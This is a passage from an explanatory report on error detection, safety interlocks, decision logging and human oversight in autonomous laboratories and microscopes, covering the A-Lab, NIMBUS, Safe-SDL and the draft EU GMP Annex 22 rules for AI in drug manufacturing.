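Researchers could test the software by loading a compound known to be disordered, telling the software that the target is the ordered version, and counting how often it reports success. Such samples would serve the same purpose as the random control sites in the MINFLUX experiments. They would also show whether newer programs do better, such as the one in *Dara* (2025), which compares several explanations for each pattern.

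The same problem occurs outside Berkeley. Juelsholt (2025), in *Continued Challenges in High-Throughput Materials Predictions*, warns that prediction tools still often misclassify known disordered compounds as new ordered ones. His example is TaCr₂O₆, which Microsoft's MatterGen model predicted and which turned out to be disordered when chemists made it.

### The same mistake with stem cells

Suppose a robot tests recipes for turning stem cells into insulin-producing cells, and software scores each dish by the share of cells that stain for insulin. Culture medium often contains added insulin, which cells can absorb, so a cell may stain without having made any. A controller that chooses recipes by this score might then favour those that put more insulin in the medium, even if the pipettes, incubator and camera are all working properly.

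As with the powders, the remedy is to test the rival explanation. A stain for C-peptide, a fragment left over when a cell makes its own insulin, would help distinguish cells that produce insulin from cells that have only absorbed it.

Nobody seems to have documented such an error in an unattended stem-cell laboratory. The nearest biological example is the Agentic-J analysis, in which the code ran to completion but missed half the parasites in dying cells.

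### Faults that wake a student

The A-Lab handles physical faults much better. When a rack jams, a sample spills or a powder runs out, work halts and a graduate student receives an e-mail and a Slack message. The student can then look through the laboratory's cameras and try to fix the problem remotely (Sisson, 2026, *Autonomous labs are running science experiments 24/7*). The supplement to the corrected paper adds that a fault pauses only the affected task while other stations keep running, and that most faults have step-by-step recovery instructions.

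Over 18 months and 2,455 samples, the average fault rate was about 3.9%, and it generally fell as the staff learned what could go wrong. Mechanical problems, such as a robot arm failing to pick something up, made up 89% of the faults. Broken crucibles destroyed about 0.5% of the samples, or roughly 12.

These faults are easy to notice because they stop the machine from completing a step, whereas a wrong verdict lets the run continue and looks like a success. In the A-Lab's case, the public objections came from a chemist who read the published paper, and the correction followed more than two years later.

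Some physical faults go unnoticed too. Most robots in autonomous laboratories cannot detect their own handling errors as they happen, according to Chemspeed's *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories* (2026), which describes a camera system that inspects the robots' work. Even a perfect record of the robots' handling would not have revealed why the A-Lab could not make CaCr₂P₂O₉, because part of the phosphate evaporated in the furnace. This left 0.37 phosphorus atoms for every metal atom instead of the intended 0.66. The researchers found this by measuring the product's elements with energy-dispersive X-ray spectroscopy.

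The A-Lab now combines that technique with diffraction, according to a conference abstract from nanoGe. The added measurement can reveal missing phosphorus, or show whether calcium is present in a sample whose diffraction pattern would look almost the same without it. It cannot by itself show whether the atoms are ordered, which was the most common point of dispute.

For those cases, the software could report "inconclusive" and alert a person whenever a known compound fits the pattern about as well as the target does. The team made this comparison by hand for the correction. An ambiguous pattern would then stop work on a target, just as a jammed rack does. But ambiguous patterns may be far more common than jammed racks. As Leeman and colleagues point out, a robotic laboratory that has to wait for people to analyse its samples may be no faster than a traditional one.

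## NIMBUS and Safe-SDL: proposed limits, records and stop controls

A jammed rack stops the A-Lab because the robot arm can't finish its movement. But some bad commands run to completion and scrape a lens or save a mislabelled image. When nobody is watching, only software or hardware can block them, and two proposals from 2026 describe how. NIMBUS is working control software for electron microscopes in materials science, and Safe-SDL is a general design for self-driving laboratories (SDLs). Neither is specific to live-cell imaging, but they describe their safeguards in more detail than any of the biological systems discussed so far.

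### Rules for an unwatched microscope

*A common control and data layer for automated electron microscopy* (Lim, Pattison and colleagues, 2026) presented NIMBUS in November. With NIMBUS, a script on a separate workstation sends requests, such as one to move the stage, to a small program on the microscope's computer. The same script can run microscopes from two manufacturers, JEOL and Thermo Fisher. Every request goes through the same checks, whether it comes from a person, a fixed algorithm or a language-model agent.

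NIMBUS never changes the accelerating voltage, runs vacuum cycles, operates the automatic sample loader or overrides the beam shutter. Only a person can do these things, presumably because a mistake could be expensive. Lim and colleagues compiled this list of prohibited operations while testing the software on real microscopes.

Other rules protect the data. An electron microscope can record either an image of the sample or a diffraction pattern, depending on its mode. If a script requested a diffraction pattern in imaging mode, the microscope would save an image labeled as diffraction, and nothing in the file would reveal the mistake. NIMBUS therefore checks the mode first and rejects the request if the mode is wrong. The script has to switch modes with a separate command, because a hidden automatic switch could disrupt a later step.

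NIMBUS also rejects values outside the instrument's range and settings the microscope can't apply. Ignoring such a setting would be worse than stopping, because a spectrum taken with the wrong setting looks just like a correct one.

Only one user's program can control the microscope at a time, and any other program gets a message that the instrument is busy. Without this rule, a colleague's program could move the stage during an imaging series that takes hours.

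Before an experiment starts, NIMBUS compares the hardware it needs with what the microscope reports, so a missing detector stops the experiment at the start instead of halfway through the night. JEOL's interface can't report the microscope's model, so a person enters it and NIMBUS checks the entry against the type of electron gun. If they don't match, NIMBUS blocks the connection, because the wrong model would put subtly wrong information into every file.

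### When a ban causes the error

Lim and colleagues at first banned more operations, including beam blanking, which keeps the electron beam off the sample between exposures. As a result, NIMBUS took an image while the beam was blanked and stored the noise as a normal image. The software now checks the blanker before each image, unblanks the beam if necessary and restores the original state afterwards. The researchers now try to avoid any change to the instrument that NIMBUS cannot detect and record, rather than every risky operation.

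A live-cell microscope could fail the same way. If a safety rule kept the fluorescence shutter closed and the software didn't check the shutter, the microscope would record dark frames all night and the detector would find no events.

When the microscope can't report a quantity, such as the electron dose, the NIMBUS file lists it as unavailable and gives the reason. A zero in its place would look like a measurement, and in a closed loop it could change the next experiment. For example, if a broken cell counter returned zero, a controller might lower a drug's dose as if the drug had killed every cell.

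### Safe-SDL: from valid code to a safe action

*Safe-SDL* (February 2026) addresses what it calls the "Syntax-to-Safety Gap", the problem that a command can be valid code and still be dangerous when carried out in the lab. For example, a computer can check that an instruction to heat a flask is correctly written even if it has no information about what is in the flask.

The design begins with an operational design domain, a term from self-driving cars for the conditions under which a machine may operate. Engineers write each condition as a function $c_i(x)$ of the laboratory's state $x$, which includes temperatures, positions and stocks. The laboratory is within its limits when

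$$c_i(x) \le 0 \quad \text{for every } i$$

For an incubator that must not exceed 38 °C, the function is the temperature minus 38.

Being within the limits at this moment is not enough. A stage one millimetre from a lens hasn't hit anything, but at full speed it may be unable to stop in time. *Safe-SDL* therefore adds a control barrier function, which restricts how fast the safety margin may shrink. If $h$ is the margin and $\gamma$ is a constant that the engineers choose, a common form of the rule is

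$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

Suppose a stage is moving the rim of a dish towards a lens, and $h$ is the remaining gap minus a 0.5-millimetre reserve. With $\gamma$ set to 2 per second, the stage may approach at up to 10 millimetres per second when the gap is 5.5 millimetres and up to 1 millimetre per second when the gap is 1 millimetre, and it must stop when the gap reaches 0.5 millimetres.

If the AI requests a faster movement, the software replaces the request with the closest permitted one:

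$$u^* = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{AI}}\|^2$$

Here $u_{\text{AI}}$ is the requested command, and the search covers only commands $u$ that satisfy the barrier rule. A request for 4 millimetres per second would go through unchanged until the gap shrank to 2.5 millimetres, and then the stage would slow.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the measurements and the model of the equipment. If someone loads a taller dish without updating the software, the calculated gap is too large and the stage may hit the lens even though the software applied the rule correctly.

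Before any movement starts, the command also has to pass through a procedure called CRUTD, modelled on database transactions:

1. **Create:** the AI submits a request, and the system logs it with the AI's reasoning.
2. **Read:** the system reserves the equipment, so that no other process can use it, and reads the sensors.
3. **Undergo:** a simulation of the laboratory runs the whole action, including the states in between.
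4. **Test:** the software compares the simulated result with the limits.
5. **Do:** the equipment carries out the action and aborts if the sensors depart too far from the prediction.

A final step confirms that the equipment reached the intended state. A small program called the safety kernel, separate from the AI that plans the experiments, authorises each action. Its small size makes it easier to prove mathematically that its logic is correct, but such a proof doesn't cover the sensor software that supplies its data.

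### What the researchers tested

Lim and colleagues tested NIMBUS on real instruments. On a JEOL microscope in Stuttgart, it recorded a survey image, X-ray spectra, a map of the elements and a diffraction pattern in 59 minutes. A person chose the regions. The same workflow ran on a Thermo Fisher microscope in Berkeley, but the researchers assembled the standard records after the session and an operator filled in several settings.

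The unattended demonstration, a series of 29 images at different tilts, used an earlier version of NIMBUS without the new recording system or the common control language. The researchers did not evaluate NIMBUS with an AI agent in charge. They added several rules after noticing minor problems on the microscopes, but they report no trial in which they sent faulty commands and counted how many got through. Such a trial would be fairly easy, because the software comes with a simulated microscope.

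*Safe-SDL* contains no experiment of its own and leaves results from real deployments to later versions. It bases its argument on other groups' systems and on benchmarks in which language models often failed to recognise laboratory hazards. Newer models may do better on those benchmarks, but a laboratory would still want limits that don't depend on the model being right.

The most detailed example in *Safe-SDL* is a chemical reaction in which the AI planned to add all the catalyst at once. The simulation predicted a rise to 300 °C, the safety kernel rejected the plan, and the AI proposed adding the catalyst drop by drop over 30 minutes. *Safe-SDL* calls this a documented intervention but does not name the reaction or give a date. It also proposes performance measures, such as the share of safe operations that the system wrongly blocks, but reports no values.

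The proposal would let a laboratory become more autonomous after a number of operations, "typically hundreds", without incident. Even after 300 such operations, the true incident rate could still be as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. At that rate, a microscope that makes 1,000 stage moves a night would average about ten incidents a night.

### A stage move with the objective raised

On many light microscopes, a high-magnification objective sits a fraction of a millimetre below the plate's glass bottom. If the stage moves to another well while the objective is raised, the lens can scrape against the plate, even though the move command is valid and the destination is within the stage's range.

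NIMBUS does not control light microscopes, but someone could apply its rules to one. If a script tried to move the stage while the objective was too high, the range check would pass the command. A check of the instrument's state would read the objective's height and reject the move, and the script would then have to lower the objective as a separate step. This works only if someone has written a rule connecting the objective's height to stage moves. Some of NIMBUS's rules are added only after testing reveals a problem, so a new type of collision might happen once before there is a rule to prevent it.

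In Safe-SDL, the simulation would move a virtual stage along the whole path. It would find the collision even without a rule for that move, as long as it had the right dimensions for the plate and lens. If the dimensions were wrong, the command would reach the real stage. The barrier function could still stop the move, but only if it used a separate sensor or better measurements.

NIMBUS would reject the command, while Safe-SDL's barrier function would change it, and the change can affect the data. If the stage stops short of the intended well, the next image shows the wrong place, though Safe-SDL's confirmation step should catch this. A changed exposure time is easier to overlook. If a safety limit cuts an exposure from 100 milliseconds to 50, the cells look half as bright, and an analysis that uses the requested exposure would report half as much protein. NIMBUS avoids this kind of error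 by recording the value it reads back from the instrument after setting it.

### The wrong cell

Suppose the controller misclassifies a resting cell as dividing and requests a ten-minute film of it. The script lowers the objective before moving the stage, the cell is within range, the camera is present and the laser power is permitted, so NIMBUS's rules give no reason to reject the request. In Safe-SDL, the simulation finds no collision, the barrier function leaves the command unchanged and the confirmation step verifies that the stage arrived. The log then records a successful operation, although the film is useless.

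In a mild example from NIMBUS's tilt series, the microscope took all 29 images as instructed, but the two at the steepest tilts were unusable because something shadowed the sample.

*Safe-SDL* describes a more serious case from automated chemistry. A synthesis made the intended product and a by-product of the same mass. Mass spectrometry could not distinguish them, so the system went on to the next steps and produced a complex mixture. The remedy was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which depends on a molecule's structure as well as its composition.

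A microscope could also use a second measurement. CelFDrive's users, for instance, checked two further markers before approving a cell. Engineers could turn this check into an interlock that prevents filming unless a second marker confirms the choice of cell. The interlock would have its own false alarms and misses, so it would need the same testing as the first detector.

A simpler interlock could cap the total light any one cell receives. This would limit the harm if the controller chose the wrong cell, but would not prevent that mistake.

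### Stopping with living cells on the stage

Whenever a run finishes, fails or is interrupted, NIMBUS carries out a list of clean-up steps, such as stopping a scan and closing the data file. It attempts each step separately, so one failure doesn't prevent the rest. It also sets a time limit on its connection to the microscope. The manufacturers' interfaces have none, so a frozen instrument could otherwise leave a run waiting forever.

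Safe-SDL aborts an action when sensor readings deviate from the prediction. For biological laboratories, it proposes suspending all work when contamination exceeds a limit. It also recommends protection that needs no software, such as a valve that opens under excess pressure. NIMBUS likewise supplements the manufacturer's interlocks. Clean-up code can't run on a computer that has lost power, so a live-cell microscope would also need something like a hardware timer that closes the light shutter when the computer stops responding.

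An emergency stop for such a microscope should turn off the light and stop the stage, but it must keep the incubator warm because the cells may die if they cool.

*Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" after a failure. Rollback can restore an earlier version of a database record, but it cannot undo a cell's exposure to light or to a drug that a robot has added. More modestly, NIMBUS keeps the data from an interrupted run, marks the run as incomplete and can resume it later under the same identifier. For living cells, the record should also show how long the interruption lasted, because cells keep dividing while the microscope is idle.

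### What a decision log needs

After a run, someone may want to know why the microscope filmed one cell and not its neighbour, and they will need more than the film to find out.

| What to record | What a reviewer can find out |
|---|---|
| The input image, exactly as the model received it | Whether it showed an event |
| The model's version and the image-processing settings | Whether the same software gives the same score again |
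| The score, including scores of cells it did not select | How close the decision was, and what it may have missed |
| The threshold at that moment | Whether the rule called for the action |
| The requested action and the action carried out | Whether an interlock or a fault changed the command |
| The times of the image, the decision and the action | Whether the trigger came too late |
| The instrument's state, such as focus, position and light level | Whether the image was reliable |
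| Human interventions | Who changed a setting or skipped a cell, and when |

Suppose a user logs in at 1:50 a.m. and lowers the microscope's trigger threshold from 0.80 to 0.70. At 2:14 the microscope films a cell with a score of 0.72, which looks like a normal trigger to anyone who sees only the score and the current threshold. But every film after the change was selected by a different rule, so pooling these films with the earlier ones could bias the results.

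The event-triggered STED software already saves the images that led up to each trigger, along with its settings and timings. To investigate missed events, a reviewer also needs records from the times when nothing triggered. Scores take up little space because one a second for 16 hours is 57,600 numbers per cell or field. Saving every image from the same run would take up about 480 gigabytes with a camera of 2,048 by 2,048 pixels and two bytes per pixel. A laboratory that can't store that much could keep all the scores, the images around each trigger and a random sample of the rest.

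Lim and colleagues suggest having an AI agent read its data directly from the NIMBUS record. The record would then show what information was available at each decision, but an agent may use only part of that information. The agent that Slautin and colleagues tested used a text summary to decide when to stop, so its log would have to include that exact summary as well as the images it was based on.

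Safe-SDL would cryptographically sign each entry so that any later alteration could be detected. The signature wouldn't show whether the original entry was correct, so it wouldn't reveal, for example, that the software had logged the wrong model version.

### Gaps in the metadata standards

Microscopists already have standards for metadata, the information stored with an image about how it was made. *Making Sense of Metadata Mess* (2024) summarises a scheme with three categories, covering sample preparation, image acquisition and later analysis. A controller's decision doesn't fit neatly into any of them, because it involves image analysis that happens during the experiment and determines which images the microscope takes.

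*Better reporting is better science* presents a checklist of the minimum that any publication with microscopy data should report. Unlike a published method, which describes an experiment as a whole, a decision log needs an entry for each choice. According to the German BioImaging society GerBI-GMB, no general metadata standard covers all bioimaging experiments, although researchers have proposed several partial ones, such as the Open Microscopy Environment (OME) data model.

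File formats are less of an obstacle. According to its documentation, pymmcore-plus, a Python library for controlling microscopes, lets a program attach any named value to each frame. The OME-TIFF file format has dedicated fields for only some of these values, such as exposure time and stage position, while the Zarr format stores all of them as given. A laboratory could therefore save a detector's score today. But if one laboratory calls it "score" and another "event probability", software can't reliably combine their data.

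NIMBUS had this problem with NXem, a standard for electron microscopy that has no field for the imaging mode. Lim and colleagues store such values in a separate, clearly marked section instead of inventing official-looking names. It would be reasonable to store scores and thresholds there temporarily too.

The Smart Microscopy Working Group at Euro-BioImaging, a European network of imaging facilities, is trying to make smart microscopes more compatible. Its February 2026 paper, by Hinderling and colleagues, proposes shared standards and modular software. Rafael Camacho, a co-chair, wants clearly defined ways for outside software to communicate with commercial microscopes, so that facilities can add their own image analysis without losing the manufacturer's support. The group says on its website that no reference specification yet exists for the functions such software needs, and that it is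 working on one.

These proposals mainly aim to make different systems work together. They would also help with record-keeping if the microscope had to report its state as well as accept commands. There is still no agreed set of fields for recording the decision itself, including the model version, score, threshold, rejected candidates and human interventions. The working group would be well suited to define them because it includes manufacturers as well as researchers.

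### Sample mix-ups and other silent failures

Even a good decision log can describe the wrong sample. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences*, an August 2026 roadmap, warns that silent failures, gradual drift, contamination, sample mix-ups and ambiguous instructions can ruin a well-planned biological experiment. If someone swaps two plates before a run, the results will be recorded under the wrong treatments even if every robot works perfectly.

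The roadmap calls for "audit-grade" execution, in which instruments supply evidence that a machine can check. For example, a barcode scan at each transfer would catch swapped plates, but not a plate filled with the wrong cells, because the barcode identifies only the container.

Catching that error requires measuring the contents. In one NIMBUS record, the researchers declared the sample as silicon, but the X-ray spectrum also showed germanium. The difference was harmless because the sample was a calibration standard known to contain both. The file keeps the declared and measured compositions separate, so a reader can compare them. A biology laboratory could similarly record the name on a flask separately from the results of a genetic test of the cells inside.

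Under the roadmap, scientists set the goals and limits, AI agents help plan and coordinate the work, and instruments carry it out. People verify and interpret the results and keep control of decisions with serious consequences.

### When should the machine wait for a person?

Researchers disagree about how much people should do between setting the goal and reading the result. Ochiai, Tahara-Arai and colleagues (2025), in *Automating care by self-maintainability for full laboratory automation*, make the strongest case for leaving that work to the machine. They note that automated laboratories still depend on people to restock supplies, adapt protocols and deal with errors. In their ideal laboratory, a scientist would give an instruction such as "replace medium at 80% cell density", and the system would work out the rest. They still want the system to log critical decisions and let people intervene.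 If a robot dropped a plate, for example, the system might prompt the scientist to decide whether to continue with the others.

Le Cong, a Stanford researcher and co-founder of the laboratory-AI project LabOS, told the biotechnology magazine GEN that people should set the destination but need not always do the driving. He cited a 68% lower crash rate for autonomous vehicles than for human drivers. The comparison is weak because a scientist may not be able to tell that a result is wrong, whereas a passenger can see whether the car has crashed or reached the right address. Cong also wants people to lead throughout, and recommends telling an AI that "any actions not explicitly stated in the protocol need human approval".

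Helleckes, Putz and colleagues (2026), in *Perspectives for artificial intelligence in bioprocess automation*, favour sustained oversight. They expect most laboratories to combine a few highly automated processes with others that people carry out or supervise. Some tasks are too rare or expensive to automate, and others, such as experiments that could make a virus more harmful, are too dangerous to leave unattended. They want clear rules on when a system may act and when it may only make suggestions, and a mandatory human check whenever a measurement falls outside its expected range.

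Both sides want people to set the goals and be able to intervene, so they are closer than their slogans suggest. They differ mainly on what should make the machine wait. Cong's rule depends on the action, while the rule from Helleckes and colleagues depends on the measurement. The framework reported by R&D World requires a human check at every transition between stages of a project.

A check based on expected ranges trades false alarms against missed faults, as a detector's threshold does. If the range covers 95% of normal measurements, a fault-free run of 1,000 measurements will trigger about 50 calls to a person. Widening the range to three standard deviations either side of the mean reduces this to about three, if the measurements follow a normal distribution, but allows larger faults to go undetected. Frequent false alarms also make it harder for people to stay attentive.

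Neither Cong's rule nor the range check would catch the film of the wrong cell, because filming a cell is part of the protocol and a resting cell can produce normal measurements. A person would have to look at the films. If 20% of them showed the wrong cell, a reviewer who checked 20 at random would have a 99% chance of finding at least one error. If only 1% did, the chance would be about 18%, so a short review would probably find common errors but miss rare ones.

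## EU GMP Annex 22: validation rules for AI in drug manufacturing

Annex 22 is a draft annex to the European Union's guide to good manufacturing practice (GMP), the rules government inspectors use to judge drug manufacturers. It would be the guide's first annex written specifically for AI. Using NIMBUS or Safe-SDL is voluntary, but inspectors can ask manufacturers to prove that their equipment and software work.

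GMP covers the production of medicines and their active ingredients, and the laboratory tests that production depends on. Quality-control laboratories test raw materials, check batches before sale and look for microbes in the rooms where workers fill sterile vials. According to Cleanroom Technology, GMP's basic requirements include documenting every step and validating the critical ones.

### Where the text stands in December 2026

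Inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of drug inspectorates from around the world. The consultation ran from 7 July to 7 October 2025 and drew about 1,300 comments. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4* now lists it as closed. In February, EMA (2026) expected the final document by the end of the year.

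The July 2025 draft of Annex 22 appears to be the latest public version. On 4 November, Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI* described the annex as still a consultation draft. The news page that carries PIC/S's *Joint stakeholders consultation on the revision of Chapter 4 on Documentation* (2025) lists no final text up to 12 November.

The final text of Annex 22 would probably not apply as soon as it is published. *The 3-year work plan for the Inspectors Working Group* (EMA, 2026) sets a target of sending the text to the Commission in the last quarter of 2026, and the Commission then has to publish it. The Commission published another revised annex on 23 June 2026, and it took effect three months later. With the same delay, an Annex 22 published in late December 2026 would apply from late March 2027.

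### Why only frozen models qualify

PIC/S's draft *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. These models should be static (they do not keep learning in use) and deterministic (the same input always gives the same output). This excludes generative AI and large language models from critical uses. Companies may use them in other GMP work if a qualified person is responsible for ensuring that the outputs are suitable.

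Both conditions are justified. If a model keeps learning after it is tested, the test result may no longer hold. With a deterministic model, an investigator can run the same image again and get the same answer if a contaminated batch reaches patients.

A company can still retrain a static model occasionally, but it must then treat the new version as a change and decide whether to repeat the test. A model can be both static and deterministic and still be inaccurate. For example, a deterministic network that misses pale colonies in an image will miss the same ones each time it analyzes that image.

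### A network that counts colonies

Suppose a drug manufacturer leaves plates of nutrient jelly open in a room where workers fill sterile vials. Any microbe that lands on a plate grows into a visible colony, and even one colony requires an investigation. Technicians now count the colonies by eye, and the manufacturer wants a neural network to count them from photographs.

The factory first writes a description of the intended use. It covers the type of plate, the incubation time, the camera and the lighting, and lists common and rare variations, such as merged colonies, mould, colonies at the rim and drops of condensation that look like colonies. It also divides the plates into subgroups, for example bacteria and mould. A process specialist must approve the description before acceptance testing starts.

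The same specialist sets the acceptance criteria in advance, which must be at least as high as the performance of the process the network replaces. The factory therefore has to measure how well its technicians perform. If it used their own counts as the correct answers, they would score 100% by definition. A microbiologist could instead put known microbes on some plates and mix them with clean plates. If the technicians notice growth on 95% of the plates that have it, the network's recall must also be at least 95%.

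The test set must be large enough for "adequate statistical confidence", but the draft gives no number. If the network finds growth on all of 59 plates that have it, the factory can be 95% confident that recall is above 95%, because

$$0.95^{59} \approx 0.048$$

But a network with a true recall of 98% would have no misses on 59 plates only about 30% of the time. With 260 plates and up to seven misses allowed, the same network would pass about 85% of the time, and the factory would have the same protection against accepting a bad network. If only 1% of routine plates show growth, the factory would need about 26,000 routine plates to collect 260 with growth. It would probably have to grow microbes on most of the 260 deliberately, and laboratory strains may look different from the microbes in its rooms.

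If the factory takes its test images from a larger collection, the network's developers must never have had access to them. The factory also has to record how many times it uses the test images. If a technician photographs one plate on three days, all three pictures should go into either the training set or the test set, as Brooks and colleagues arranged for their cells. Before the draft appeared, Alstrup (2021), in *Questions to critical GxP AI/ML applications*, had already asked companies for evidence that their test data did not come from the same subjects as their training data.

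During the test, the software records which parts of each image influenced the result, for instance as a heat map. A specialist might then discover that the network responds to handwriting on the culture plates instead of to the microbial colonies.

### What to do with undecided plates

Under the draft, the factory should consider having the network output "undecided" when its confidence is very low. A technician would then read the plate.

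Suppose 10 of 1,000 plates have growth. The network reports growth on six of them, marks three as undecided and calls one clean. It also marks 77 clean plates as undecided. Its recall depends on how the factory counts the undecided plates:

| How the factory counts undecided plates | Recall |
|---|---|
| As misses | 6 of 10, or 60% |
| Leaves them out | 6 of 7, or 86% |
| As read by a technician who gets them all right | 9 of 10, or 90% |

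The draft does not specify which method to use, so the factory should choose one before the test. The factory should also limit the share of undecided plates, because a network that marked every plate as undecided would never be wrong.

The undecided outcome does nothing for the plate that the network confidently called clean.

### Drift and a new camera

Once the network is in use, the factory has to monitor both its performance and its inputs. Monitoring the inputs is easier because it doesn't require knowing the right answer for each plate. The software can track the brightness of the photographs or the share of undecided plates, and a sudden change may mean that a lamp is failing.

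Performance is harder to monitor because growth is rare. If the network misses growth on one in 1,000 of the plates it calls clean, a technician who rereads 50 of them a week will find a miss about every 20 weeks. The factory could instead add ten plates with known growth each week. If the network's recall fell from 98% to 80%, the chance of it missing two or more of those ten would rise from under 2% to 62%.

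Then the camera breaks, and the factory replaces it with a newer one. Under change control, the factory must document the replacement and decide whether to test the network again. It can skip the test only with a full justification, which would be hard to give here because a new camera can change the apparent size of the colonies. A similar change probably caused much of CelFDrive's trouble with HeLa cells.

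The old test photographs can't show whether the network works with the new camera, because they came from the old one. Rephotographing the old plates probably wouldn't help either, since colonies keep growing and the jelly dries out. The factory would need fresh plates, and technicians could count colonies by eye until the network passed. If it failed and the developers retrained it on photographs of those plates, the next test would need another fresh set.

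### How often people accept a wrong reading

A company can also test a model less thoroughly if the model only advises a person who makes the decision. The draft then requires the company to monitor that person's training and consistency as it would for any manual process, and may also require a person to check every output. Less thorough testing is reasonable only if people notice the model's mistakes.

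Experiments with medical images suggest that human reviewers often don't catch an AI's errors. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. When the suggestion was right, all groups graded about 80% of the mammograms correctly. When it was wrong, this fell to 20% for inexperienced radiologists, 25% for moderately experienced ones and 46% for the most experienced. Some of the wrong grades may have differed from the AI's suggestion, so these figures don't show exactly how often the radiologists accepted wrong suggestions.

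A study closer to colony counting found a smaller effect. In *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology*, Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues (2025) had 28 trained pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in microscope images. The AI improved their results overall, but the experts gave up initially correct estimates after wrong advice at a reported rate of 7%. The rates in the two studies are not directly comparable because they measure different things. The pathologists may also have been less swayed by wrong advice because they formed an opinion before seeing the AI's answer.

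Suppose the network misses 5% of the plates with growth. If a technician reviews every plate and independently catches 95% of those misses, 0.25% of the plates with growth go undetected. If the technician instead accepts half of the network's wrong readings, 2.5% go undetected, ten times as many. Having the technician count before seeing the network's reading would help, but it would also remove most of the time saved. A quicker check is to show the technician some deliberately wrong counts and record how many they correct.

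Reviewers who see one result at a time can miss some errors. In Pharmaceutical Online, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes an AI tool that graded the risk of manufacturing problems. Its developers had trained it at a sterile manufacturing site. At a packaging site, it never graded a problem above medium risk, partly because it looked for words such as "sterile". Quality staff approved every grade because each looked plausible, and they noticed the pattern only when they compared several months of results. This is one consultant's account, not an experiment, but it shows why reviewers should examine results together as well as separately.

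### Audit trails in Europe and the United States

An audit trail is an automatic record of changes to data. Two older sets of rules cover it: the EU's Annex 11, on computerised systems, and Part 11 of Title 21 of the US Code of Federal Regulations. Annex 11 dates from 2011 and was not written with machine learning in mind, as European Pharmaceutical Review points out.

| | EU Annex 11, current version | US 21 CFR Part 11 |
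|---|---|---|
| When a system needs an audit trail | The company decides from a risk assessment | Whenever the rule covers its electronic records |
| What the trail contains | Changes and deletions that matter for GMP | The time of operator entries and actions that create, change or delete records |
| Reason for each change | Required | Not required by Part 11 itself |
| Regular review of the trail | Required | Not required by Part 11 itself |

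The two are more similar in practice than they appear, because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has used discretion in enforcing the audit-trail requirement since 2003 and has recommended that companies use risk to decide whether to keep an audit trail.

Both rules mainly cover changes people make to records. If a technician lowered the network's threshold at night, the audit trail should show it. Neither rule clearly requires the software to keep the score that led it to call a particular plate clean. The draft of Annex 22 requires companies to log confidence scores only during testing. To reconstruct a routine decision, a factory would therefore need to keep a fuller log than these rules clearly require.

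The EU is also revising Annex 11, with stricter controls on audit trails. By April, the drafting group had sorted about 2,900 comments but had not reviewed them in detail, according to Paris (2026), in *European GMP Regulations*. The final version of Annex 11 is due at the same time as Annex 22.

### The FDA's credibility framework

In January 2025, the FDA published draft guidance on AI that produces information to support regulatory decisions about drugs, including decisions about manufacturing. Under its seven-step framework, a company defines the question, specifies the model's role in answering it and assesses the risk. The company then plans how to show that the output is credible, carries out the plan, documents the results and decides whether the model is good enough for that role.

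Under the FDA's framework, the risk depends on how much the model influences the decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. A model's influence is high if it alone decides whether a room is free of microbes, but lower if a second test must also find none, in which case less evidence may be enough. Unlike the draft of Annex 22, the framework does not exclude any type of model.

The FDA guidance was probably still a draft in mid-2026. EMA (2026) published notes of a June meeting that mention aligning European guidance on clinical development with "FDA draft guidance", without giving its title. EMA and the FDA had jointly published general principles for good AI practice in January.

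### Industry's objections

Many comments on Annex 22 concern its exclusion of certain models. ISPE, an association of pharmaceutical engineers, wants companies to be allowed to use continuously learning models and language models in critical work if they evaluate the models rigorously and justify the risk. It argues that allowing only static models will restrict innovation.

EMA may stop basing the rules on whether a model is deterministic. Brendan Cuddy, who chairs the inspectors' group, said in an interview with O'Connell (2026), *What Reliance, Annex 1, And AI Mean For The Future Of GMP*, that the drafters would consider basing them instead on a model's effect on patients and products, and on how well a company can reduce the risk.

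The agency then held an expert workshop on 30 June and 1 July. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* workshop notice include whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for generative AI whatever the safeguards, and how a manufacturer can track changes to a model that runs on a supplier's computers. Such changes would be a serious problem for the factory because the supplier could make them after the model had passed the test.

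Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, argues that lifting the ban would make little difference because language models can't meet the draft's other requirements. Nobody outside the developer knows what they were trained on, their explanations come after the fact, and their probabilities don't measure whether a statement is true. The first obstacle seems manageable because a factory can photograph new plates after the model's training has ended, which the draft already accepts as a way to keep test data independent. The factory can also measure how often the model is right at each level of confidence, but showing which features led to a decision is harder.

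Companies have also asked for templates, checklists and clearer rules on training data. At the February meeting, regulators replied that very detailed rules may not be feasible because so much depends on context. Cuddy told O'Connell that the drafters were still considering how to handle training data.

### Discovery research is mostly exempt

Most experiments that unattended microscopes and laboratories now run fall outside all of these rules. GMP applies to manufacturing, and the FDA's draft guidance excludes drug discovery. Part 11 covers electronic records that other FDA rules require or that companies submit to the agency. Some research done before clinical trials, such as animal safety studies, must follow FDA rules, but a biologist filming dividing cells usually does not have to.

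But if a company takes a network from a research laboratory and uses it to test batches of a drug, even if the network did well in the original research, the company would have to define the new use, measure how well the people it replaces perform, and collect test data that the developers have never seen.
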